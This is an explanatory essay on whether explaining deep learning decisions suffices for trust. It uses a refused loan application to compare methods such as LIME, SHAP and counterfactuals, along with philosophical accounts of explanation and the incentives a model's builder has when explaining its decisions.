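# Explainability and trust: whether explaining a deep learning model's decisions is enough to make them trusted

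## What explainability and trust mean, and why they were linked

Explainability is the ability of a computer model, or of a method applied to it, to give an account of why the model produced an output. It became a pressing concern with deep learning, the branch of machine learning in which large neural networks learn from examples how to classify or predict. Lenders, hospitals and courts use machine learning in decisions about people, and much of the research on explaining such models rests on the hope that people who receive an explanation will trust the decision. This hope combines several ideas that are easier to separate with an example.

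### A refused loan

Suppose a woman with an income of £30,000 applies to a bank for a loan. (The income comes from an example in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017); the other figures are invented.) The bank turns her application into a row of numbers, such as her income, debts and years at her address. A neural network multiplies these numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. It repeats this over many layers until one number remains, say a 30% chance that she will fail to repay. The bank lends only if that chance is below 20%, so it turns her down.

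Nothing in that chain is yet a reason, so the bank runs a second program to write its letter. This program ranks the inputs by how far they pushed up the estimate and matches the top few to stock phrases. In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation B governs such letters. According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide to the rule from the trade association America's Credit Unions, the lender must give specific principal reasons and cannot simply cite a failing score. But it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

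Several parties are involved in this refusal or affected by it. The builder, which may be the bank or a software company, made the network and usually produces its explanations too. The bank is the deploying organisation. A loan officer uses the output, much as a clinician uses a diagnostic score. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. An outside examiner, such as a regulator or an auditor, may review the case later. Any of them can receive an explanation, and they want different things from it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers use explanations for debugging, while regulators may demand a formality that conflicts with the simplicity end users look for.

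### Why the builder cannot read off the reason

People may call a model a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps the function secret, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The bank's network could be a black box for both reasons. Publishing every weight would end the secrecy, but the network would be just as complicated.

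A network's complexity makes it hard to understand even for the engineers who build it. They choose its design and the data it learns from, but they typically do not set the individual weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly until the predictions improve. According to Wachter and colleagues, the resulting network can have millions of interdependent variables. Engineers can inspect every weight and rerun the whole calculation, and still find no single weight that represents a reason such as "income too low".

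One alternative is to build an inherently interpretable model instead, one that a person can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules. Rudin's main example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in the US justice system, uses more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. A model with three rules, about age and number of past crimes, predicts this equally well. If the bank had used a list like that, the list itself would be the explanation.

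The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computed. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be perfectly faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while misdescribing how it works. For example, most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both, an explanatory model built on race could imitate their predictions fairly well while citing a factor those models do not use.

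The argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A statement about a single decision, such as "with £45,000 you would have got the loan", can be exactly true.

### The kinds of explanation

The bank's ranked list is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Two methods of producing feature attributions come up often.

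Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For the loan it would go roughly like this. The program makes up a few thousand applicants by varying the real applicant's details, and runs each of them through the network. It gives every invented applicant a weight, large for those who resemble her and small for those who do not. Then it fits a linear model, a plain weighted sum of a few inputs, to the network's outputs. Writing f(z) for the network's output on an invented applicant z, g(z) for the linear model's, and π(z) for the weight, the program looks for the g that makes the total of

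π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, while keeping the number of inputs in g low. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They may be badly wrong about the network in general and still be about right for people like her. They may also fail near her case: Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the network is highly non-linear even there, a faithful linear account may not exist.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. It starts from the model's average output for that group, called the base value, and divides the difference between that and the output for her among her inputs. Suppose the average risk is 10%, hers is 30%, and only her income and debts matter. Taking account of her income first raises the estimate from 10% to 18%, and adding her debts raises it to 30%.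 In the other order, debts raise it from 10% to 14%, and income raises it to 30%. Income contributes 8 points in one order and 16 in the other, so SHAP assigns it the average, 12. Debts contribute 12 and 4, so they get 8. The two shares add up to the 20-point difference between her risk and the average.

The number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of inputs (twenty inputs have over a million subsets) that in practice the software estimates the shares. The averaging rule comes from game theory, where these shares are called Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only one satisfies three reasonable-looking conditions, one of which is that the shares sum to the output. But that method is unique only once someone has decided how to represent an applicant whose income is "unknown", and a different decision gives different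 numbers.

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant who was refused a loan would have been offered one if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Such an explanation can be found by searching for a small change that flips the result, without explaining how the network works internally. Wachter and colleagues wanted the applicant to be able to understand the refusal, contest it, or do something different next time. Usually many counterfactuals are true at once (a higher income, or perhaps a smaller loan), and the one with the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some things about a person are hard to change.

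A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. If the bank's system also took in a photograph of the house that the applicant offered as security, the map might highlight the roof, but it would not show whether the roof counted for or against her, or why. Rudin reproduces a case in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", made from the same photograph of a dog, look essentially the same.

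Finally, the bank might use a language model, a network that generates text, and have it write out its reasoning. The model might write "the applicant's income is low relative to the sum requested", much as a loan officer would. This explanation is also an output of the network, generated before or after the decision, and its plausibility is no evidence that it matches the computation behind the decision.

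Whatever its form, such an explanation describes the model, not the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish between asking why a system denied someone a loan and asking why that person is not creditworthy. A network can score people accurately using proxies that have no causal effect on whether they repay. An applicant who mistakes the system's reasons for the causes of their poor creditworthiness may try to change the wrong thing.

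### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of confidence in a system or the people who run it. A person can trust a single output or the model as a whole, and Ribeiro and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Reliance is acting on an output, whether or not one trusts it. A loan officer may think a model's score is nonsense but follow it because the bank insists. That officer relies on the score without trusting it. The applicant doesn't decide whether to follow the score, so her trust or distrust shows in whether she accepts a refusal or contests it.

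Trustworthiness means deserving trust. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) calls the two mismatches between trust and trustworthiness "unwarranted trust" and "failed trust". The examples of both in the table come from that paper.

| | The system is trustworthy | The system is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | Warranted trust: a loan officer has confidence in a score that is accurate and fair | Unwarranted trust: a judge has confidence in a racist system for assessing defendants |
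| People do not trust it | Failed trust: an elderly person distrusts a navigation system that works very reliably | Warranted distrust: an applicant doubts a score that rests on faulty data |

A persuasive explanation can lead people to trust a system whether or not it is trustworthy, which is desirable only when it is. An explanation cannot by itself repair a faulty system. But under the fuller definition that Kästner and colleagues give, trustworthiness also depends on whether a person would be justified in believing that the system works, and an explanation can contribute to that justification.

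Appropriate reliance means following an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It is finer-grained than anything in the table because it applies to each output separately. A system that is right nine times in ten may well deserve trust, but an officer who follows it every time will still be wrong about one applicant in ten.

### The assumption, and the programme built on it

Kästner and colleagues named the belief that links explainability and trust the Explainability-Trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." They collected twelve quotations from the research literature that more or less assert it, and five that qualify it, mostly by limiting it to "appropriate" trust. The idea behind it is reasonable. If a person learns how a system reached its output, and this fits their sense of how a good decision is made, they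 gain a reason for confidence.

In an early example, an explanation rightly lowered trust in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. Their explanation method, LIME, then showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. But the people reading the explanation were machine learning researchers looking for faults in their own model, which is about as favourable a setting as an explanation can have.

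In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, made the link between explanation and trust the basis of a large programme. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asked for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The typical user was an intelligence analyst who needed to know why an algorithm had flagged some activity for investigation. The agency suggested three strategies: altering deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, building interpretable models, and experimenting on a black-box model from outside, for which it cited LIME.

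The call also claimed that accuracy and explainability were in tension, and illustrated this with a chart. Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, and being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and predict better. That was one project, and it used structured records. Rudin grants that deep learning has major advantages in image recognition, but it is far from obvious that a black box is needed for something like a loan application.

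The programme started in May 2017 with eleven teams of developers and one team studying the psychology of explanation. In the psychologists' model, which Gunning and Aha describe in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, the mental model affects how well the user does the task, and the whole process leads to appropriate or inappropriate trust. DARPA wanted its evaluators to measure these steps rather than take the hypothesis for granted.

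DARPA narrowed the test at the outset. When bidders asked whether explanations should suit the user's knowledge, the agency replied in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that they need not. The evaluations would use people of average expertise in the problem domain. Research on how explanations create trust was in scope, but trust between humans and machines in general was not. These limits allowed the programme to test whether an explanation helps a typical analyst, but it was poorly suited to showing whether the same explanation would help a loan applicant, or whether trust comes mostly from something other than explanations. By July 2021, near the programme's end, about 12,700 people had taken part in its studies, and in *Explainable AI (XAI)* its manager, Turek, was distinguishing the needs of developers, end users and regulators.

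### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

The quotations that Kästner and colleagues collected make different claims about explainability and trust. One calls explainability a "pre-requisite for practitioner trust", which means trust requires it. Others say that explanations enhance trust, which means only that they help. Neither claim implies that an explanation is sufficient for trust.

If explanation is necessary for trust, the applicant cannot trust the refusal without one, yet she might trust it because a regulator audits the bank's lending every year. If explanation helps, the letter makes her more likely to trust the refusal, or better able to judge whether she should. If explanation is sufficient, the letter is enough for trust even without testing, audit or appeal. Each of these claims can be about whether she will trust the refusal or about whether she would be right to. An experiment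 can show whether she will trust it without settling whether she should.

In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that explainability may be necessary for trust but is unlikely to be sufficient. Newman gives the example of students in England who learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam results partly by their schools' past performance, and protested as a result.

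People who ask for an "objective" explanation may likewise mean an accurate one, the only correct one, one from a disinterested party, or one that others can check. The bank's letter could be accurate without being any of the other three.

An explanation may not be enough for trust if it was not made with its recipient in mind, because it may explain nothing to that person. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that sends a lay applicant a SHAP chart as the reason for a refusal. An explanation that comes from the builder may also not be objective. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) observe in *ExpProof* that a bank that refuses a loan has an incentive to give an explanation the applicant cannot contest instead of one she could use to prove discrimination in court.

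## Philosophical arguments about recipients, builders and trust

Long before deep learning, philosophers were arguing about whether every explanation is an explanation to someone. If a bank sends a refused applicant a SHAP chart that she cannot read, we could say that the chart is an explanation she fails to understand, or that it explains the refusal to the bank's data scientists but not to her. If every explanation is an explanation to someone, we have to specify the recipient before we can say whether the bank has explained its decision.

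### Explaining to someone

The case for tying an explanation to its recipient goes like this:

1. An explanation is an answer to a why-question that somebody asks.
2. Whether an answer is adequate depends on what the asker already knows and what they want to find out.
3. Therefore, whether an explanation is adequate depends on who receives it.

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen (1980) tells a story about a man who explains the height of a tower on his estate. The man built it in 1930 to mark the spot where, by family legend, an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 that year, so he made the tower 175 feet high. This explanation satisfies a guest who wonders why he chose that height rather than another, but it doesn't help an engineer who wonders how so tall a tower stays up.

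AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation* summarises van Fraassen's theory, in which a why-question has three parts: the topic, which is the fact in question; the contrast class, which is the set of alternatives to it; and the relevance relation, which determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer. The loan applicant's topic is that the bank refused her. She may be contrasting this with the bank accepting her, or with the bank refusing her sister. She may want to hear about anything the network responded to, or only about things she can change. Her question also assumes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. If the bank refused her sister too, "why me and not her?" has no answer, and the helpful response is to correct the assumption.

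Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 social science publications to argue that AI researchers should study how people explain things to one another. One of the main findings is that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else, and they often leave the alternative unspoken. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of small creatures. Someone who asks why it chose "spider" and not "beetle" needs to hear that spiders have eight legs and beetles have six. Someone who asks why it chose "bee" and not "fly" needs to hear about the sting and the extra pair of wings, since both insects have six legs. A companion paper by Miller and colleagues, *Explainable AI* (2017), adds the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that this makes explaining easier, because the explainer needs to know how the two cases differ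 but not every cause of either.

SHAP compares the applicant with the average of a reference group, a comparison she did not choose. In the worked example of her 30% risk, income received 12 points and debts 8, so a letter based on SHAP would put income first. Suppose she wants to know why the bank lent to her sister, who has the same income but average debts. In that example, the sister's risk would be 18%, under the bank's limit of 20%, and the whole 12-point gap between them is due to debts. The SHAP figures are correct, but they rank income first when the answer to her question is debts.

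In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) argue that an AI system is explainable only relative to an audience and a purpose. They treat explaining as communication that aims at understanding, and understanding as the ability to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. In their example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he needs Jill, who understands it well enough to repair it. They define a system as explainable by a given explainer to a given audience to the extent that the explainer can convey information that lets the audience draw the inferences needed for the purpose at issue.

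Whoever is discussing the system decides what purposes an explanation should serve, and these may differ from what its audience wants. For example, a regulator who thinks applicants should be able to contest a refusal can judge a bank's letter by whether it helps them do so, even if a particular applicant only wants to know whether to try another bank.

Nyrup and Robinson also show that simple wording is not enough. They imagine a system that uses street cameras to predict traffic jams at a junction. Its rule is very simple: activity in a certain set of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule means nothing to a person. If they show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, a person can see why the rule works and guess that roadworks might break it. If they show a car park in another part of the city, a person knows what the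 system responds to but not why it would matter.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected to van Fraassen that if audience and purpose settle what counts as an explanation, anything can explain anything. To avoid this, he would have to limit what counts as relevant, and so admit that good theories have some objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which he would not accept. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replies that the objection misunderstands the role of context in the theory. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also cares about the recipient and wants research on explaining AI to start from what its users can understand, but still dismisses van Fraassen's theory as lacking any objectivity.

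Nyrup and Robinson accept part of the charge. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the only aim is to help the relatives tell themselves a coherent story, true or not. If the relatives believe in astrology, the position of the stars would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson reply that this is almost never the only aim. Relatives usually want an account that is at least partly true, and giving them only a comforting one would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. Once the audience and purpose are fixed, an explanation objectively serves them or fails to. This seems right for the loan, since an applicant cannot use a false account to contest a refusal or improve her chances. But it also lets a bank that wants to send customers away quietly call a soothing letter a good explanation, and its critics then have to argue about the bank's aim.

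In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. That history is the same for everyone, so on this view the truth of an explanation does not depend on who receives it. For example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car may all help to cause a crash, and each has causes of its own. One person calls the tyre the cause, another the drink, and another the upbringing that made the driver reckless. They do not contradict one another, because each has picked out a part of the same history that matters for some inquiry.

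Lewis lists seven ways to explain badly. The information may be false or insufficient, or the explainer may have no good reason to believe it. The other four concern the recipient, who may already know the information, want a different kind, be unable to take it in or believe it, or keep a false belief that the explainer failed to correct. Lewis concludes that "there is no special subject: pragmatics of explanation," because the same faults can spoil an account of the Melbourne tram network.

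The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Lewis accepts contrastive questions, such as why he visited Melbourne in 1979 and not Oxford or Uppsala. The right answer is that a university in Melbourne invited him. He also went because he likes good philosophy and plenty of trains, but that would have been a cause of his going to any of those places. A neural network shows how little use the shared causal history may be to a recipient. The bank can record every step of the calculation, which is close to the complete history of the output inside the machine. A printout of all of it would be entirely truthful, but the applicant could not use any of it.

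So the argument's conclusion holds as a claim about adequacy. Whether an explanation is true of the model doesn't depend on who receives it, but whether it is adequate depends heavily on the recipient. Páez would relax even the requirement of truth, arguing that understanding can rest on useful falsehoods, as it does when scientists reason with idealised models. That is a fair description of how science works, but a physicist who assumes a frictionless plane knows roughly where the assumption fails, while a loan applicant given a simplified account of a network doesn't know where that account is wrong.

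The form of an explanation also matters in practice. A letter of refusal allows very little interaction, and a bank that never hears back from the applicant cannot find out what she already believes or which comparison she has in mind. Nyrup and five co-authors have since revised explanatory pragmatism and now argue that explanation is an interaction rather than a transfer of information, in a paper summarised in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026).

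### What trust needs besides an explanation

Even an explanation that suits its recipient perfectly may not be enough for trust. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A person should trust a system only if it works properly and they would have good grounds for thinking so.
2. An explanation cannot make a system work properly, and it may not give its recipient such grounds.
3. Someone with good grounds must still weigh what they stand to lose if the output is wrong.
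4. Therefore, an explanation is not sufficient for trust.

The first premise follows the definition of trustworthiness that Kästner and colleagues propose. A system is trustworthy to a given stakeholder in a given context if and only if:

(a) it works properly in that context, and

(b) the stakeholder, on coming to believe that it does, would be justified in the belief.

They leave "works properly" vague on purpose. A hiring system has to be fair to work properly, whether or not anyone wrote fairness into its specification. The context matters because a scoring model might do well on applicants with long credit histories and badly on people who have just moved to the country. Condition (b) is about the stakeholder. A new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist who has no insight into how it works,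 even though the system and its performance are the same for both.

An accurate explanation can help with condition (b), because it gives people some understanding of the system. Kästner and colleagues call this a theoretical point, since a survey of what people feel cannot settle whether a belief is justified.

They also give three reasons why an explanation may not raise a person's trust. The person may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a fault, or the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system. Only the last counts against the explanation. If the bank's letter showed, accurately and in plain English, that the applicant's postcode counted for more than her record of repaying debts, she would have good reason to trust the bank's model less, and a clearer letter should lower her trust further. Anyone who judges explanations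 by how much trust they produce will therefore sometimes prefer a worse explanation to a better one.

Kästner and colleagues point out that a developer may simply want more people to use a product, whether or not it deserves their trust, while society wants people to trust reliable technology and not unreliable technology. A frank explanation serves society's aim whether the product is good or bad, but it serves the developer's aim only if the product is good.

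The third premise comes from Páez, who supposes that a model has predicted accurately for a long time and that its user has received a clear post-hoc explanation. That is still not sufficient for trust, Páez argues, because trust involves a decision to accept an output and act on it, and people with different interests, resources and appetites for risk will decide differently on the same information. (This is trust in a sense close to reliance.) Some simple arithmetic shows why. Let p be the chance that an output is right, G what a person gains by acting on a right one, and L what they lose by acting on a wrong one. On average, acting on it pays only if

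p × G > (1 − p) × L

With p at 88%, the loss can be up to about seven times the gain. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model that predicts whether people with brain injuries will recover consciousness, and it is 88% accurate on patients outside its training data. A hospital planning its beds might well accept those odds, while a family deciding whether to end life support might not, and neither would be making a mistake. An explanation can change p, for instance by showing that this patient is unlike those the model learned from, but it does not change L. Páez leaves open whether decision theory is the right way to analyse trust, and the formula is too crude for a family making that decision. But it shows that people can agree about a model and its explanation and still disagree about whether to trust the model.

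A loan applicant differs again, because she has no output to act on. She can accept the refusal or contest it, and her choice will depend partly on how much time and money a complaint would take.

People may also trust or distrust the explanations themselves. Natarajan, Binns and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say*, borrow an account of trust in AI from Jacovi and colleagues, in which a user trusts a model if they can anticipate what it will do and accept being vulnerable to the results. Such trust is always limited to certain uses, so the developer should supply a contract that states those uses and shows that the model can be trusted in them. Natarajan and colleagues want contracts for explanation methods too. If a method tells people how to get a different decision next time, its contract should cover only that use, and nobody should trust the method to expose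 errors in the model or rank the most important inputs.

They complain that critics have attacked SHAP and counterfactual explanations for failing to do things that the papers introducing them never promised. This is slightly unfair to Wachter and colleagues, who did say that counterfactuals should help people understand, contest or change a decision, though they offered these as aims, not guarantees. The contract view is useful mostly because it shows how little an explanation can honestly promise. A bank that tells an applicant "With £45,000 you would have got the loan" makes a promise about one number and one decision, and it can keep that promise while running an unfair model.

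A more radical objection is that explanation and trust conflict. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* treats trust as including an unquestioning attitude, a readiness to set aside doubts about reliability. But a decision-maker has to examine an explanation critically to benefit from it. On this view, a loan officer cannot both trust a system and make good use of its explanations, and one remedy the paper suggests is to give these roles to different people. The argument is convincing if trust is all or nothing, but less so if an officer can be fairly confident in a system and still examine the cases that seem strange, as people do with most of their colleagues.

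### Trust without explanation

Explanations may be unnecessary for trust as well as insufficient. Most people who take a painkiller could not say how it works. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out several versions of this view before arguing against it. In the best-known version, London (2019) points out that medicine has often used treatments that worked before anyone knew why. London argues that where doctors do not understand the underlying causes anyway, choosing a more explainable system over a more accurate one means missed diagnoses and needless tests. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output because a reliable process produced it. Reliability in their sense requires more than a good test score. It also depends on how people designed, tested and maintained the system, and on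 whether its outputs make sense to experts. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard however well it scored. Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination by comparing a system's decisions across groups, without looking inside it.

The coma model is a good example for this side. According to Nyrup and Robinson, it correctly predicted the recovery of seven out of eight patients whom doctors had scored below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support. A relative who knew that would have a strong reason to take the model's predictions seriously, with or without an explanation. This is compatible with Kästner and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness, since a record of success can also justify the belief that a system works.

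Buijsman answers the argument partly by its own standard, accuracy. Patients and applicants care about the accuracy of the final decision, which a person usually makes using the model's output. Buijsman cites experiments in which people ignored a system more accurate than they were, or copied one without checking it. Mistakes also have to be corrected. When Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an amber traffic light, anyone could guess the cause from the shape and colour. The causes of subtler errors are harder to guess, and an applicant who accepts all the facts on her file but disputes the reasoning needs to know that reasoning to make her case.

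Another argument for explanations does not depend on results. Buijsman takes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh the idea that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which means being able to argue their own case, plan around the rules that govern them, and hold someone to account for mistakes. A system that gave no explanations would deny them this even if it were perfectly accurate.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better decisions once all these problems are counted, the argument from results gives no reason to reject it. He also concedes that today's methods mostly fail to supply the kind of explanation the arguments require. He proposes using opaque systems only in supporting roles, so that a person can explain the final decision without explaining the system.

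Track records also have a weakness, because somebody has to find out when the system was wrong. This is hardest for the decisions that people most want to challenge. A bank learns which of its borrowers fail to repay, but not which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a family ends life support because a model predicted no recovery, nobody will ever know whether the prediction was wrong.

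A related defence of opaque systems is that their critics apply a double standard, because human minds are opaque too. Peters (2024) makes this case in *Living with Uncertainty*, in a debate with the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen about the use of AI in science. Koskinen holds that scientists cannot take responsibility for a classification if they cannot explain the criteria behind it. Peters gives the example of a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She points to the plaques in one region of the brain, says that she trained on thousands of such scans, and notes that her past diagnoses have been highly accurate. She cannot prove that only these plaques led her to her conclusion, since irrelevant features can influence people without their noticing, yet we still think her reasons are good. Peters argues that an AI system with a suitable explanation method could supply all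 three kinds of reason, and that if these are not enough, no scientist deserves trust either.

Peters refutes the demand for complete transparency, which no human could meet, but still requires more than accuracy. Developers must also validate and monitor the system, work with experts in the field, and make sure that its explanations are understandable and sufficiently faithful.

An explanation from a machine does not necessarily serve the same purposes as one from a person. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes for which the law makes officials give reasons: better decisions, fair procedure, respect for people as agents, and the authority of whoever decides. Having to give reasons improves decisions because a judge who knows she must justify a ruling takes more care over it. Running SHAP on a network afterwards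 does not change the network's calculation. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations to end users fail at the first three purposes and do well only at the fourth, making people accept the decision. That is worrying, because people may accept a decision that the explanation has made no better or fairer.

This view may be too pessimistic. The people who build a network can feel pressure to justify it, even though the network itself can't. A bank that has to list the reasons for its decisions may hesitate to feed postcodes into its model, but only if the list has to be honest.

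### When the builder explains

People often object that an explanation from a model's builder is not objective. This objection is hard to judge without defining four meanings of "objective". An explanation is accurate if it matches what the model computed. It is uniquely correct if no equally accurate explanation would give different reasons. It is disinterested if whoever gives it has nothing to gain from how the recipient takes it. It is checkable if someone else can test it.

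An explanation can easily have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This may be accurate, and anyone who can rerun the model with that one number changed can check it. It is not uniquely correct if paying off her car would also have got her the loan, and it is certainly not disinterested. A university researcher with no stake in the decision might give a disinterested explanation of the same model that is inaccurate. A false explanation can also be checkable, since people can test it and find that it is false.

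The objection about interest can be put as follows:

1. The builder usually chooses which explanation the recipient gets.
2. When the two are in dispute, the builder gains from an explanation that the recipient cannot use against it.
3. If the recipient gets only one explanation and cannot test it, the builder loses little by misleading them.
4. Therefore, in a dispute, the builder's explanation is not by itself a good reason to trust the decision.

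Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In a cooperative context, everyone involved wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model, or a company develops a system for detecting skin cancer with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context, interests conflict, as they may over a loan, a job, a university place or bail. They argue that much of the technical research on explanations has assumed cooperation, while the law mostly calls for explanations where interests conflict.

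The premise about what the builder has to lose rests on how trust grows between people. We ask an expert for reasons, see whether they fit what we expect of a good decision, perhaps get a second opinion, and over the years come to trust someone whose reasons hold up. An expert in such a relationship has a motive to be truthful, because a bad explanation will cost them our trust later. Bordt and colleagues point out that this requires both that the recipient can test explanations and that the relationship continues. One can write the condition down. If a builder gains g from a misleading explanation, has a chance q of being found out, and would then lose future business or goodwill worth V, honesty pays only when

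q × V > g

V is close to zero for an applicant who deals with the bank only once, and q is close to zero if she cannot test the letter. Either condition is enough to remove the incentive.

The bank, however, may be in a longer relationship than the applicant is, because it writes to thousands of applicants, who can compare their letters, and answers to the same regulator year after year. An outside body with real access could raise both q and V, even if no single applicant can. The premise is therefore strongest where nobody collects and compares the explanations.

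The distinction between cooperative and adversarial contexts is not always sharp either. The doctors who helped to develop the skin cancer system share its maker's aims until a patient sues over a missed tumour, and then the same explanation becomes evidence in a dispute. Bordt and colleagues also treat a system's developer and the organisation that uses it as one party, on the ground that their interests typically align. But a bank that has bought faulty software might welcome an explanation that exposes the fault.

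Defenders of builders can reply that builders know the model best. Peters lists some checks that developers can run on their own explanations. They can mask the inputs that an explanation highlights and see whether the model's performance drops, compare whether LIME and SHAP highlight similar inputs, or add noise to the data and see whether the explanation stays the same. An outsider without the model can do little of this. Besides, having an interest in a claim does not make it false, just as a mechanic who earns money from replacing brakes may be right that the brakes are worn.

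Both replies are correct, but they don't change the conclusion much. Peters is writing about science, where developers and researchers mostly want the same thing. A list of checks that a builder could run doesn't show that a particular builder ran them or published the results. Miller warns that the experts who understand these models best are badly placed to judge which explanations help lay users.

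The mechanic's customer can ask to see the brake pads, and the mechanic would have to lie to deny that they are worn. The bank may be able to mislead the applicant without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that for a complicated model there is generally no such thing as the "true internal reason" for a decision. Each explanation method relies on its own assumptions, and when researchers run several of them on the same decision, they often get different answers. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have got the applicant her loan, the bank can mention the income and leave out the postcode, and everything in its letter will be true. The four meanings of "objective" are connected here, because if decisions had uniquely correct explanations, a builder could mislead people only by saying something false. Decisions usually don't have them, so an interested party can mislead people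 by choosing which true explanation to give.

The applicant has reason to want the letter checked by someone who can see what the bank left out, though this doesn't mean she should disbelieve it. How far anyone can check it without full access to the model is partly a mathematical question. Bordt and colleagues conclude that using a black box always leaves its owner some discretion. A society that will not allow that discretion in some kind of decision should forbid black boxes there and require inherently interpretable models. The bank would still choose the rules, but it could no longer choose among different accounts of them.

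## Computational tests of whether a decision has one correct explanation

Researchers can test whether a decision has one correct explanation by running several explanation methods on the same decision from a model they know well and comparing the results. This needs no human subjects. Bordt and colleagues compared four methods on a decision about one person.

Bordt and colleagues trained a model on Adult-Income, a dataset based on the 1994 US census, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was a gradient-boosted tree, which adds together many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. It used 12 inputs, including age, occupation and weekly hours, and classified 87% of the people in the test data correctly. They then calculated how much each input had contributed to the prediction for one person, using two versions of SHAP, LIME,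 and a method that scores inputs using counterfactuals from the program DiCE.

The four charts look quite different, even though the person, the model and the prediction were the same each time. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, while DiCE put capital gains first. The paper prints the charts for the first six people in the test data, including this one, so the example was not picked out of thousands for being striking. Two methods sometimes agree closely about a person and sometimes hardly at all.

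### The choices open to a builder

After choosing an explanation method, the user still has to choose its settings. With LIME, these include how many invented people to create and how quickly to reduce their weights as they become less like the real person. A search for counterfactuals requires a measure of the distance between the real person and the altered one. Some methods also involve chance. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that runs an approximate version of SHAP twice, with different random numbers, and gets two different sets of important inputs. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines the effect of such settings on explanations of models that detect floods in satellite radar images. The methods it covers hide part of an image and record how the prediction changes, and the result depends on how they hide it.

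Even a single counterfactual method can produce many explanations for the same decision. Bordt and colleagues counted them on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each. For a common type of black-box model, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.

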